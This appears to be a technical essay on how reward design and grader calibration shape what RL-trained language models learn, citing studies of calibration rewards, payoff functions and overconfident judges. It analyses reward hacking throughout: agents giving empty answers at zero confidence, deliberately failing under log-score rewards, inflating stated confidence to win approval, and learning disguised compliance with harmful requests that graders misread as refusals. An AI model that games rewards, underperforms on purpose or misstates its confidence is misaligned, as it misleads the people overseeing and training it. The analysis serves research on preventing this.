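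Splitting the Brier loss into its components does not separate the two graders either, because both have a calibration term of 0.0225, a resolution of 0.01 and a base uncertainty of 0.24. Their log losses do differ, but the comparison wrongly favors the skewed grader. Scoring the careful answer at 0.55 adds 0.047 to the expected log loss, while scoring it at 0.85 adds 0.072. The constant grader has a lower Brier loss than both, but it gives every answer the same reward, so the agent learns nothing from it.

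A grader can also have a low average loss despite a large error on a rare response. Suppose that before optimization, 999 in every 1,000 of the agent's responses have a true probability of being correct of 0.6, and the grader gives them 0.6. The remaining one has a true probability of 0.05, but the grader gives it 0.95. This error adds only 0.0008 to the average Brier loss. But at β = 20, the optimal agent gives the bad response 52% of the time, and its accuracy falls from 60% to 31%. Best-of-1,000 sampling would pick it 63% of the time.

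A low Brier loss gives some protection when optimisation is weak. Best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely as under the base policy, so it can raise the mean squared grading error by at most a factor of N. If that error is 0.01 under the base policy on a given prompt, the average score of the chosen response exceeds its average true probability by at most √(0.01N). This bound is 0.2 for best-of-4, which is useful, but 1 for best-of-100, which is already the largest gap possible between a score and a probability.

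Even that calculation needs the mean squared grading error, and people can usually measure only the total Brier loss. The two are equal when the text settles whether the answer is correct, as in arithmetic, because q(1 − q) is then zero. Otherwise, the total is an upper limit on the mean squared grading error. The total also determines how much noise random audits would add to a corrected reward, so reducing it is useful even though a low total doesn't guarantee that the agent's incentive is sound.

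### Paying the agent for its own confidence

Another arrangement removes the grader's estimate from the reward. The agent answers a question and states its confidence u that the answer is right. An answer key then gives the outcome c, and a scoring rule computes the reward from u and c. This gives the agent a reason to report its confidence accurately, but the agent also chooses the answer, which determines the probability q that the answer is right.

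If the reward is the Brier score alone, −(u − c)², an agent that reports u = q has an expected reward of −q(1 − q). For a serious attempt with a 70% chance of success, that is −0.21. But any agent can get 0, the highest possible reward, by giving a nonsense answer with a stated confidence of 0.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) fixes this by adding 1 for a correct answer, a method called Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). The reward becomes c − (u − c)², where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and u is the stated confidence. If the agent states its real chance of being right, q, its expected reward is q − q(1 − q) = q². This rises with q, so the agent does best to give the answer most likely to be right and to state its confidence honestly.

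The same bonus does not fix the log score. The expected reward at honest confidence is q + q log q + (1 − q) log(1 − q), which falls as q increases to 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27, and rises after that.

| True probability q | Brier score alone | Correctness + Brier | Correctness + log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 0.27 | −0.20 | 0.07 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
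| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With the log score, the expected reward stays below zero until q reaches about 0.65. An agent whose best answer has a 60% chance of being right therefore gets a higher expected reward by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting a confidence of 0.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and derive a test for it. When the agent honestly states its confidence u, the slope of its expected reward equals the reward for being right minus the reward for being wrong, both evaluated at u. The agent has an incentive to fail wherever that difference is negative. For correctness plus Brier, the difference is 2u, which is never negative. For correctness plus log, it is 1 + log(u / (1 − u)), which has no lower limit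 as u approaches 0, so no finite bonus for correctness is large enough to remove the incentive to fail.

Under any proper rule, the reward for being right never falls as confidence rises, and the reward for being wrong never rises. The gap between them is therefore smallest at the lowest confidence the agent can state, so a designer only needs to check that it is positive there. A designer may be able to keep the log score by scaling it down until it passes this check. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the lowest possible confidence was 1/202, and multiplying the log term by about 0.19 was enough.

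They also prove that every reward that passes the test is a weighted mixture of quizzes, apart from constants added to the rewards for right and wrong answers. In a quiz with threshold t, a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), so answering has a positive expected reward only if q is above t. This is the same as Schervish's mixture of decisions, except that the agent chooses whether to answer.

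### What agents learned from these rewards

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one paragraph from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the agent would often have reason to be unsure. The agent reached 63.0% accuracy with an ECE of 0.37 when rewarded for correctness alone, and 62.1% with an ECE of 0.03 under the RLCR reward. On mathematics, accuracy was 72.9% with the correctness reward and 72.7% with RLCR, while ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

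The improvement carried over only partly to new material. On six datasets unlike the HotpotQA training questions, RLCR's ECE averaged 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the agent trained for correctness alone, but 0.21 is still a large error. The gain on HotpotQA was also smaller with a newer model, Qwen3-8B, whose ECE fell from 0.36 to 0.23.

Damani and colleagues then took an agent trained for correctness and continued training it on the Brier score alone. Its accuracy fell to zero as it learned to write empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Its ECE and Brier loss were also zero, the best possible values. When they applied the Brier reward only to the text where the agent analysed and stated its confidence, so that the reward could not change the answers, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08.

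One experiment tested the log score on an artificial task in which the agent saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution and had to predict the next one, but could also give an invalid answer. When the reward was correctness plus the log score, the agent gave the invalid answer with a confidence of 0 on nearly every problem. Its accuracy was zero, compared with 34.4% when the Brier score replaced the log score.

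On HotpotQA the log version reached 59.5%, and Damani and colleagues saw no evidence of hacking. But their test questions came with both necessary paragraphs, so an agent that had learned to give up when evidence was missing would have lost little accuracy on that test.

Tan and colleagues report accuracy by difficulty, which makes this explanation more likely. They trained Qwen3-4B on a similar set of HotpotQA questions with some paragraphs removed, then used another language model to judge how often the agent abstained.

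| Reward | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, hard | Abstention, easy | Abstention, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 67% | 21% | 0% | 6% |
| Correctness + 0.19 × log | 66% | 21% | 0% | 9% |
| Correctness + Brier | 66% | 19% | 1% | 25% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 65% | 14% | 3% | 53% |
| Correctness + log | 63% | 11% | 7% | 66% |

The log reward lowered the agent's accuracy by 4 percentage points on easy questions and halved it on hard ones. The drop on easy questions is close to the 3.5 points that Damani and colleagues measured. Doubling the Brier term also creates an incentive to fail, because an answer that is certain to be wrong then earns more than any attempt with less than a 50% chance of success. Accuracy fell less than with the log score, as expected from the lower cut-off.

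Correctness plus Brier passes Tan and colleagues' test, yet the agent still abstained on a quarter of the hard questions. A likely reason is that q² is almost flat when q, the chance of being right, is near zero. A guess with a 5% chance of being right adds 0.05 to the expected reward when only correctness counts, but 0.0025 under correctness plus Brier, so the agent still gains by guessing, but twenty times less. The untrained model abstained on 27% of hard questions, so training on correctness plus Brier mostly preserved its tendency to abstain, while training on correctness alone removed it.

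The same flaw could reduce the accuracy of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, to almost exactly zero. Both the log reward and the doubled Brier reward did this on DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, where rewarding correctness alone gave accuracies between 39% and 53% depending on difficulty. On the easier Big-Math problems, the log reward reduced accuracy by less than 2 points on easy questions and about 5 on hard ones. This fits the theory, because an agent that is usually right has little to gain from failing on purpose.

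Qwen3-4B shows the same thing on DeepMath-103K, where it reached 79% with the log reward and rarely abstained. It reached only 45% with correctness alone, but Tan and colleagues report that badly formatted output distorted these runs, so the gap is not evidence for the log score.

Strictly proper rewards can still produce different levels of confidence. One of Tan and colleagues' strictly proper rewards puts most of its weight on thresholds near zero, and its weight at a threshold of 0.9 is 0.19, about a tenth of the Brier loss's. After training on Big-Math with this reward, Qwen2.5-3B overstated its accuracy by 18 percentage points on average, compared with 2 points under correctness plus Brier and 32 under correctness alone. Strict properness determines which report is best, but the weights determine how much reward the agent loses by giving a different one. A finite training run may not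 correct an error that reduces the reward only slightly.

### When stated confidence has other consequences

All these results assume that stated confidence affects the reward only through the scoring rule. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) study an agent that also gains when a supervisor approves its action, with approval depending on the agent's stated confidence. They prove that any such dependence keeps the combined reward from being strictly proper.

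Suppose the agent's reward is its Brier score, plus 0.05 if it gets approval by stating a confidence of at least 0.8. An agent with a 70% chance of success loses 0.01 in expected Brier score by stating 0.8 instead of 0.7, but gains 0.05 from approval. Exaggerating raises its expected reward whenever the true probability is between about 0.58 and 0.8. If the chance of approval instead rises at a constant rate with stated confidence, the agent adds the same amount to every report, up to a maximum report of 1. If an approved action is worth 1, that amount is the weight on approval divided by twice the weight on the Brier score.

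Lovén and colleagues tested five predictions from this theory in a best-of-N experiment with 540 configurations, and all five held. They got the same result with two more families of open models. The trilemma in the paper's title is that an agent cannot have maximum helpfulness, accurate confidence and full autonomy at once when there are some tasks it can't do reliably.

One of their two remedies is to separate acting from reporting. A separate grader does this if its training rewards only accurate probabilities. A grader that is also rewarded when users like its verdicts has the same incentive to misreport as the agent seeking approval.

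## Does it matter whether the agent is paid the probability, its logarithm or a pass/fail verdict?

Most of the examples so far use the grader's probability p as the reward. With a single grader, best-of-N selects the same output whether the reward is p, log p or log-odds, because it uses only the order of the scores. A pass/fail verdict creates ties. But training responds to the size of the differences between rewards, which depend on the payoff function f.

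The earlier guarantee for graders calibrated within each prompt holds under exact KL-regularised training for any payoff function f, because the factor exp(β f(p)) depends only on the score p. Rewarding the agent with p itself then gives the highest average quality for a given divergence from the base policy, because KL-regularised training on p maximises that quantity. The choice of payoff function matters more when the scores contain errors.

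### How the slope multiplies an error

If the agent is paid f(p), where p is the grader's probability, a small error e in p changes the reward by about f′(p) × e. The slope f′(p) is 1 when the reward is p itself, 1/p when it is log p, and 1/(p(1 − p)) when it is the log-odds. For a pass/fail verdict, the slope is zero everywhere except at the passing threshold, where the reward jumps from 0 to 1.

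| Probability | Slope of p | Slope of log p | Slope of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 101 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1.01 | 101 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 1.001 | 1,001 |

In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) consider two responses that a grader scores at 0.99 and 0.999. The rewards differ by 0.009 under both p and log p, and by 2.3 under log-odds. At β = 1, training on log-odds therefore multiplies the odds of the second response relative to the first by 10, while training on log p multiplies them by 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell two such responses apart.

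The payoff function's slope multiplies real differences as well as errors, so among answers of similar quality, a steeper slope does not make errors larger relative to real differences. It does give those answers more weight compared with answers elsewhere on the scale. If the agent is paid the log-odds, going from 0.99 to 0.999 earns 2.3, slightly more than the 2.2 earned by going from 0.5 to 0.9. If it is paid the probability itself, the first increase earns about a fortieth as much as the second.

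This weighting becomes dangerous when the grader gives a bad response a score near 1. Suppose half of an agent's responses have a 0.5 chance of being correct, almost all the rest have a 0.9 chance, and the grader scores both kinds accurately. The remaining one in 1,000 has a 0.1 chance of being correct, but the grader gives it 0.9999. To compare the payoff functions fairly, we choose β for each so that training multiplies the odds of producing a 0.9 response rather than a 0.5 response by nine.

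| Payoff function | β | Share of the overrated response | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.1% | 70% |
| p | 5.5 | 0.3% | 86% |
| log p | 3.7 | 0.3% | 86% |
| Log-odds | 1 | 67% | 35% |
| Pass/fail, cut at 0.8 | 2.2 | 0.2% | 86% |

If the reward is p, log p or a pass/fail verdict, an overrated response can earn only slightly more than one scored at 0.9. A log-odds reward has no upper limit, so one extreme score can outweigh everything else the grader gets right.

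With a pass/fail verdict, a grading error changes the reward only if it moves the score across the threshold, and then it changes the reward by the full 1. If the threshold is 0.8, a response that deserves 0.79 but gets 0.81 receives the same reward as a perfect one. If the grader's scores for the same response vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, each 0.01 added to a score near the threshold raises the chance of passing by about 8 percentage points. The agent therefore has a strong incentive to raise borderline scores slightly and almost none to improve answers far from the threshold. Partial scores don't always help much. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that rewarding the share of an answer's claims that are supported worked only marginally better than a reward of 0 or 1.

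### Scores near zero

Log p behaves like p near 1 and like log-odds near 0. If the grader gives two responses probabilities of 0.001 and 0.01, their rewards differ by 0.009 under p and by 2.3 under log p, even if both responses are plainly wrong and the gap between their scores is noise.

One very low score can also blur the comparison between better answers. Suppose a grader scores four answers to a prompt at 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.001. With p as the reward and the group's average reward as the baseline, their advantages are +0.40, +0.10, 0.00 and −0.50. With log p they are +1.95, +1.54, +1.36 and −4.85. The advantage of the answer scored at 0.5 is almost zero under p, but under log p it is 70% of the best answer's advantage.

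The steep slope of log p is useful when small probabilities are accurate. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) rewarded an agent's reasoning according to the probability, p, that the agent would then give a reference answer. They computed p from the agent itself, so no grader's misjudgment entered the reward. On short mathematics answers, p, log p and a right-or-wrong reward gave similar accuracy when the agent always chose its most likely next word. For Llama-3.2-3B on the MATH benchmark, the figures were 44.2%, 43.3% and 42.7%. When the agent instead sampled words in proportion to their probabilities, log p gave lower accuracy, 34.7% compared with 41.4% for each of the other two rewards.

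On long proofs, the probability p of reproducing the whole reference text is so small that differences in p are close to zero. Training on p did not improve the model's predictions of the proofs, while training on log p improved them to the level of ordinary supervised training. But the model trained on log p also mostly stopped reasoning before it answered, with its reasoning falling from 474 tokens (word fragments) to about 9.

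A similar loss of signal can occur at both ends of the scale. *SHIFT* (2026) describes training a video generator against a model that distinguishes real from generated clips. When the reward was that model's probability, many scores were so close to 0 or 1 that the advantages almost disappeared and training stalled. The fix was to use the raw log-odds, which preserves small differences between scores, and to cap the advantages, which limits the effect of any one extreme score.

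### Curvature and risk

A curved payoff function changes the agent's attitude to risk just as a curved grading error does. The earlier choice between a safe approach (q = 0.6) and a gamble (q = 0.95 or 0.2 with equal chances) shows this if the grader now reports every probability accurately.

| Payoff function | Safe approach | Gamble, on average | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.60 | 0.575 | Safe |
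| log p | −0.51 | −0.83 | Safe |
| Log-odds | 0.41 | 0.78 | Gamble |
| Pass/fail, cut at 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Safe |
| Pass/fail, cut at 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | Gamble |

Only a reward of p always favours the approach more likely to produce a good response. Log p makes the agent too cautious. If the gamble's worse result improves from 0.2 to 0.35, the gamble produces a good response 65% of the time, but log p still favours the safe approach. Log-odds encourage caution when p is below one half and gambling when it is above. A pass/fail verdict rewards whichever approach is most likely to score above the threshold.

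Some failures are very harmful, for instance in safety training, but that does not by itself justify rewarding the agent with log p instead of a linear function of p. If a good response is worth 1 and a bad one −100, a response with probability q of being good has an expected value of 101q − 100, which is still a straight line in q. The harm from failure should change how a response compares with a refusal, which has a fixed value, and a linear reward can capture that.

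Even when every reward is 0 or 1, the training algorithm can make the objective a curved function of s, the agent's success rate on a prompt. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that a plain policy gradient maximises the average of s, while training only on the correct samples maximises something close to the average of log s. GRPO maximises something close to the average of arcsin √s. Under GRPO, going from 98% to 99% on one prompt counts about four times as much as going from 50% to 51% on another. The curve applies to each prompt's success rate, so it affects which prompts the agent improves on but does not favour worse answers to any one prompt. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer either curve to s itself.

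### Adding up several criteria

Designers often want a response to be good in more than one way, such as helpful and harmless, so they add up a reward for each. The payoff function then changes how the responses rank, so it affects best-of-N too. Wang and colleagues compare a response that scores 0.9 on both criteria with one that scores 0.45 and 0.99.

| Sum of | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.45 and 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
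| p | 1.80 | 1.44 |
| log p | −0.21 | −0.81 |
| Log-odds | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Pass/fail, cut at 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

Under log-odds the two responses tie exactly, because near-certainty on one criterion makes up for probable failure on the other. The sum of log p is the logarithm of the product of the probabilities. If the two judgments are independent given the response, that product is the probability that the response meets both criteria, which is 0.81 for one response and 0.45 for the other.

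The sum of p is the expected number of criteria that the response meets, which is a slightly different goal from meeting all of them. A response with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.50 on two criteria scores 1.49, just ahead of one with 0.74 on both, which scores 1.48, though the second is more likely to meet both criteria (55% against 50%).

When log p is used with several criteria, one grader error near zero can act as a veto. If a grader reports 0.005 when the true probability is 0.05, the reward falls by 2.3, as much as the response could gain by raising the probability on another criterion from 0.1 to 1.

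### Preference-trained reward models use log-odds

Preference training uses log-odds by default, because its standard model, named after Bradley and Terry, equates differences in reward with the log-odds of a preference. Fix any reference response y₀ to the prompt. Then

r(y) = log-odds of the probability that y beats y₀ + r(y₀).

The last term is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it cancels and leaves the agent with the log-odds of beating the reference. Wang and colleagues note that the same applies to a reward model trained on single responses labeled good or bad, if the designer uses its raw output.

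Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, show that predictions based on near-certain preferences are fragile. Suppose a model gives response A a probability of 0.99 of beating B, and B a probability of 0.02 of beating C. The log-odds add, so A should beat C with a probability of 0.67. If training had instead set the first probability at 0.9801, the prediction would be 0.50, and at 0.9999 it would be 0.995. (The paper prints 0.96, but its formula gives 0.995.) A change of two percentage points in the first probability can therefore move the reward model's prediction from a tie between A and C to a near-certain win for A.

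### Returning to the probability

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argue for rewarding the preference probability itself in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Their general objective, ΨPO, gives each response the average of Ψ(p), minus the usual KL penalty, where p is the probability that the response beats a comparison response and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. They prove that if the Bradley-Terry model holds, setting Ψ to the log-odds gives the same optimal policy as both standard reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimisation (DPO).

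Their main objection to log-odds is that the KL penalty stops working when preferences are nearly certain. If people always prefer one response to another, the log-odds are infinite, and the optimal agent never gives the losing response, however large the penalty. Small samples often make preferences look certain when they aren't. If people prefer a response 80% of the time, three labels will all favour it about half the time.

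Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), sets Ψ to the probability itself. Suppose the base policy gives two responses equally often and people always prefer the first. If a response compared with itself counts as half a win, the first beats a random draw from the base policy with probability 0.75 and the second with probability 0.25. The rewards differ by 0.5, so at β = 1 the optimal agent gives the first response 62% of the time, whereas DPO's optimal agent gives it every time. Like DPO, IPO learns directly from labelled pairs, but its training raises the odds of the preferred response only up to a fixed target.

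Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested this only on problems with three or four possible responses. In the three-response tests, DPO drove some probabilities to 0 or 1 at every penalty they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the base policy as the penalty grew. They also explain that a separate reward model can be safer than DPO in practice because regularised training keeps the model's rewards finite. The model therefore understates near-certain preferences, which helps protect the agent from such extreme probabilities.

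Wang and colleagues reached log p by a different route. They wanted the agent to imitate the base policy's good responses, which at β = 1 means multiplying each response's probability by its chance of being good. Since KL-regularised training multiplies by the exponential of the reward, the reward has to be log p. They counted a response as good if it would beat a reference response, which gives the log-sigmoid-centred reward,

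log σ(r − r₀),

where r₀ is the reference's reward and σ is the function that turns log-odds back into a probability. For harmlessness, the reference was a stock refusal. For helpfulness, it was the estimated 85th percentile of the rewards that the base policy's responses to the same prompt received.

The experiments used a small version of Google's PaLM 2, trained with many penalty strengths so that agents could be compared at equal distances from the base policy. At every distance, judge models preferred agents trained on the transformed reward to those trained on the raw reward. Those agents also used fewer habits that the reward model overrated, such as formatting answers as lists or telling people to consult a professional. For helpfulness and harmlessness together, adding the transformed rewards beat the best weighted sum of raw rewards, both in training and in best-of-N with up to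 191 samples. Best-of-N doesn't train the agent, so training problems can't explain that result.

Neither step of the transformation improved results on its own. Subtracting the reference's reward had no effect, as expected, because it shifts all rewards for a prompt by the same amount. Applying the log-sigmoid without that subtraction made results worse. A reward model trained on preferences has an arbitrary zero point for each prompt, so without a reference the log-sigmoid flattens at an arbitrary level of response quality.

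### Preference As Reward

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use the probability σ(r − r₀) as the reward, without taking its logarithm, and average it over up to ten reference responses from the base policy. This reward, which they call Preference As Reward (PAR), is close to the one behind IPO, but it uses a reward model's predictions instead of people's preferences.

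The main comparison tested PAR against the raw reward and seven other remedies. Each agent was Gemma2-2B, an open model from Google, trained for one pass through the data with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits the size of each update. Another language model then judged each agent's answers to the AlpacaEval questions against those of the base policy, with a correction for length.

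| Reward | Win rate against the base policy |
|---|---|
| PAR | 70.8% |
| Rescaled to run from 0 to 1 (Minmax) | 67.0% |
| Average of five reward models' weights (WARM) | 60.7% |
| Log-sigmoid-centred | 47.6% |
| Raw reward | 0.1% |
| Four other remedies | 0.03% or less |

The agent trained on the raw reward stopped giving usable answers. In one example, it answered a request for slides about microchips in aerospace with a meaningless string of impressive technical words. Minmax is a more informative comparison because it only rescales the log-odds linearly, shrinking them much as a lower β would. Its 67.0% win rate suggests that a large part of PAR's advantage over the raw reward came from weaker optimisation pressure. Fu and colleagues also found that a tenfold larger KL penalty on the raw reward raised the win rate. In a second pass through the data, though, Minmax and WARM declined while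 PAR held steady, so the shape of PAR's curve seems to matter in longer training.

PAR helps mainly by delaying the decline. Fu and colleagues say it does little to improve a run's best checkpoint, and it made little difference on Qwen3-4B.

### Unstable value estimates or amplified errors?

Fu and colleagues attribute much of PAR's benefit to the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict the final reward from a partial response. PPO uses these predictions as a baseline, and a bad baseline leads to erratic updates. Large, widely spread rewards are hard to predict, and keeping the reward between 0 and 1 limits the spread. Fu and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the variance of the total reward, but the bound is 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount on later rewards. At their setting of γ = 0.999 it equals one million, so it explains little by itself. A simpler and better argument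 is that a number between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25.

The slope rule gives another explanation, which doesn't depend on a critic. Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's preference probability tracked the judged win rate up to about 0.8 but was unreliable above that. Raising the probability from 0.5 to 0.999 adds 6.9 to a log-odds reward, and 80% of that gain comes from the unreliable range, compared with only 40% when the reward is the probability itself.

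The other runs support both explanations, at different stages. With the raw reward and PPO, Gemma2-9B's reward first rose but its answers did not improve, which amplified errors would explain. Then the reward collapsed and the win rate fell to zero. An agent that exploits a grader's errors should keep getting high scores, so the collapse looks more like a failure of training, and the critic is a plausible cause.

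PAR made less difference under GRPO, which has no critic, and Fu and colleagues take this as support for their explanation. But GRPO also divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, which removes much of the amplification. When a group contains only two distinct scores, the advantages are identical under p, log p and log-odds. We would therefore expect a smaller effect under GRPO on either explanation.

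One GRPO run is evidence that the critic doesn't cause all the damage, because GRPO has no critic. When Llama3.1-8B was trained on the raw reward, the reward kept rising while the win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52. With PAR, which bounds the reward, the win rate ended near 0.62. On Qwen3-4B, however, the raw reward finished slightly ahead of PAR, at 0.84 against 0.81.

A cleaner test would train one agent on p and another on log-odds, using the group's average reward as the baseline, with no critic and no division by the standard deviation. It would then compare the agents at equal divergence from the base policy. None of the four algorithms Fu and colleagues used meets those conditions. Researchers have compared p, log p and log-odds directly in debate training, but the opposing agent also changes the incentive in that setting.

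## What does an overconfident grader teach?

An overconfident grader reports probabilities further from one half than the true ones. If it exaggerates every probability by the same rule (uniform overconfidence), it weakens some incentives and distorts the agent's attitude to risk. If it is roughly right about most responses but nearly certain that one kind of bad response is good (local overconfidence), it can teach the agent to give bad responses.

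### Uniform overconfidence

A simple model of uniform overconfidence multiplies the true log-odds by a constant a greater than 1:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a × log(q / (1 − q)), or equivalently p = qᵃ / (qᵃ + (1 − q)ᵃ).

With a = 2, a true probability of 0.2 becomes 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.64), or about 0.06, and 0.8 becomes 0.94. The responses stay in the same order, so best-of-N is unaffected. If the reward is the log-odds, the exaggeration only has the effect of a larger β.

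If the reward is p itself, the grader also changes how much each improvement earns. The last two columns of the table give the reward for raising the true probability by 0.05, first in the middle of the scale and then near the top.

| a | Score at q = 0.2 | Score at q = 0.6 | Score at q = 0.8 | From 0.50 to 0.55 | From 0.90 to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (accurate) | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
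| 1.75 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.087 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.099 | 0.009 |
| 2.7 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.132 | 0.002 |
| 9 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.359 | 0.000 |

With a = 2, turning a good answer into a very good one raises the reward by 0.009 instead of 0.05, so the agent has little reason to keep improving. At β = 10, an accurate grader multiplies the odds of the better answer over the other by 1.65, while the overconfident one multiplies them by 1.10. GRPO can restore the lost incentive when all the answers in a group are good, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It can't when the group also contains a bad answer, which makes the standard deviation much larger.

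Below one half, the reward curve is convex, so the agent can raise its average reward by gambling. Suppose one approach always gives q = 0.2, and a gamble gives 0.05 or 0.35 with equal chances. Both succeed 20% of the time, but with a = 2 the first approach earns a reward of 0.06 and the gamble earns 0.11 on average. The agent would even prefer a gamble that succeeds less often. If the better result falls from 0.35 to 0.30, the gamble succeeds only 17.5% of the time but still earns 0.08.

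Above one half, the curve bends the other way and the agent becomes too cautious. A gamble with equal odds of a 0.70 or 0.95 chance of success succeeds 82.5% of the time and earns an average reward of 0.92, while an approach that always has a 0.8 chance of success earns 0.94. The agent therefore gambles on hard problems and avoids risk on easy ones, the opposite of what it would learn from a log-odds reward with an accurate grader.

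Uniform overconfidence also changes when an agent abstains. If "I don't know" earns a fixed 0.8, the agent should answer only when its chance of being right is above 0.8. With a = 2, it answers whenever that chance is above 0.67, because the grader gives an answer with a 0.67 chance of being right a score of 0.8.

### How overconfident are language-model judges?

Temperature scaling, the usual correction for uniform overconfidence, divides the grader's log-odds by a constant, the temperature, chosen to best predict a set of labelled outcomes. If the uniform model holds, the best temperature is *a*, so fitting the temperature estimates *a* directly.

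In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) asked six open language models whether to flag about 1,400 pieces of text from seven safety benchmarks, and measured each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave the two possible answers. The temperatures that best calibrated the models ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. By contrast, *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a temperature of 1.75 for a small model that checks answers against a reference.

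A grader can have a high temperature because its scores carry little information, not only because it exaggerates good information. Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the temperature of 9.0, flagged 85% of the harmless text and was right only 54% of the time. Its scores were so uninformative that the best single correction was to pull them all close to one half. Rescaling reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 across the six models, but it changed no verdicts, so each model missed as much harmful text as before.

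Most other studies measure the ECE of a judge's confidence in its own verdict. They obtain that confidence by asking the judge for a number, repeating the question and counting votes, or reading the probability of the word that gives the verdict. The result depends on the method. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on deciding whether students' answers met the items of a marking scheme. The average ECE was 0.166 for stated confidence, 0.229 for votes and 0.235 for word probabilities. About 86% of the stated confidences and word probabilities were above 0.8, while average accuracy was between 69% and 78%. Hu also found that stated confidence was better calibrated than word probabilities for all six models.

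Calibration errors are larger on harder comparisons. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 judges on JudgeBench, whose 350 pairs each contain one correct answer and one that is subtly wrong. With stated confidence, ECE ranged from 0.12 for Qwen3-235B to 0.74 for Mistral-Nemo. GPT-4o's ECE was 0.39 with stated confidence, 0.47 with votes and 0.45 with word probabilities. Mistral-Nemo's accuracy was only 20%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so its ECE probably reflects something besides overconfidence.

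*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports that one fine-tuned Llama judge with 8 billion parameters had an ECE of 0.26 on JudgeBench and 0.007 on RewardBench, an easier test. A judge that is nearly always sure looks calibrated on tests where it is nearly always right. ECE measured on easy responses is therefore a poor guide to calibration on the difficult ones that an agent can still learn from.

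All of these figures concern confidence in a verdict. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) measured something closer to the reward by asking judges directly for the probability that an answer was correct. Across eight tasks, eight judges with 1 to 7 billion parameters had a mean Brier score of 0.41, which is worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always stating 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.23, only slightly better than that constant. The small judges' ECE averaged 0.39 before correction and 0.25 after temperature scaling with 16 labels from the same task. Some of the remaining error is sampling noise, because each test used 24 items, but some may be error that no single temperature can remove.

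Overconfidence is common but not universal. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) compares decision models, which return probabilities over a fixed set of answers instead of text. Several were underconfident. One of them, Clef, had a mean confidence of 0.66 and an accuracy of 0.76. In the same tests, Gemma, a general-purpose model, had a mean confidence of 0.98, based on its word probabilities, and an accuracy of 0.79.

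The grader in Agnihotri and Kapoor's training experiment is another exception. Their correction corresponds to an *a* of about 0.96, so its raw scores were too high but not too spread out.

Decision models can also be overconfident on one task but not on another. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* that Perplexity's Decider was well calibrated on chemistry answers, with an ECE of 0.084. On chatbots' replies to health questions, its probabilities were too extreme at both ends and its ECE was 0.148.

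### Local overconfidence

Suppose a user asks for something harmful, and a good response is a safe one. The agent can refuse, comply openly, or start by refusing and then comply. The grader scores the first two accurately but wrongly scores the third as a refusal.

| Response | Share under the base policy | q | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 80% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Open compliance | 17% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
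| Disguised compliance | 3% | 0.05 | 0.99 |

Under KL-regularised training on p, the agent first becomes safer and then much less safe.

| β | Disguised compliance | Average score | Average true probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 4% | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 50 | 22% | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 67% | 0.98 | 0.35 |

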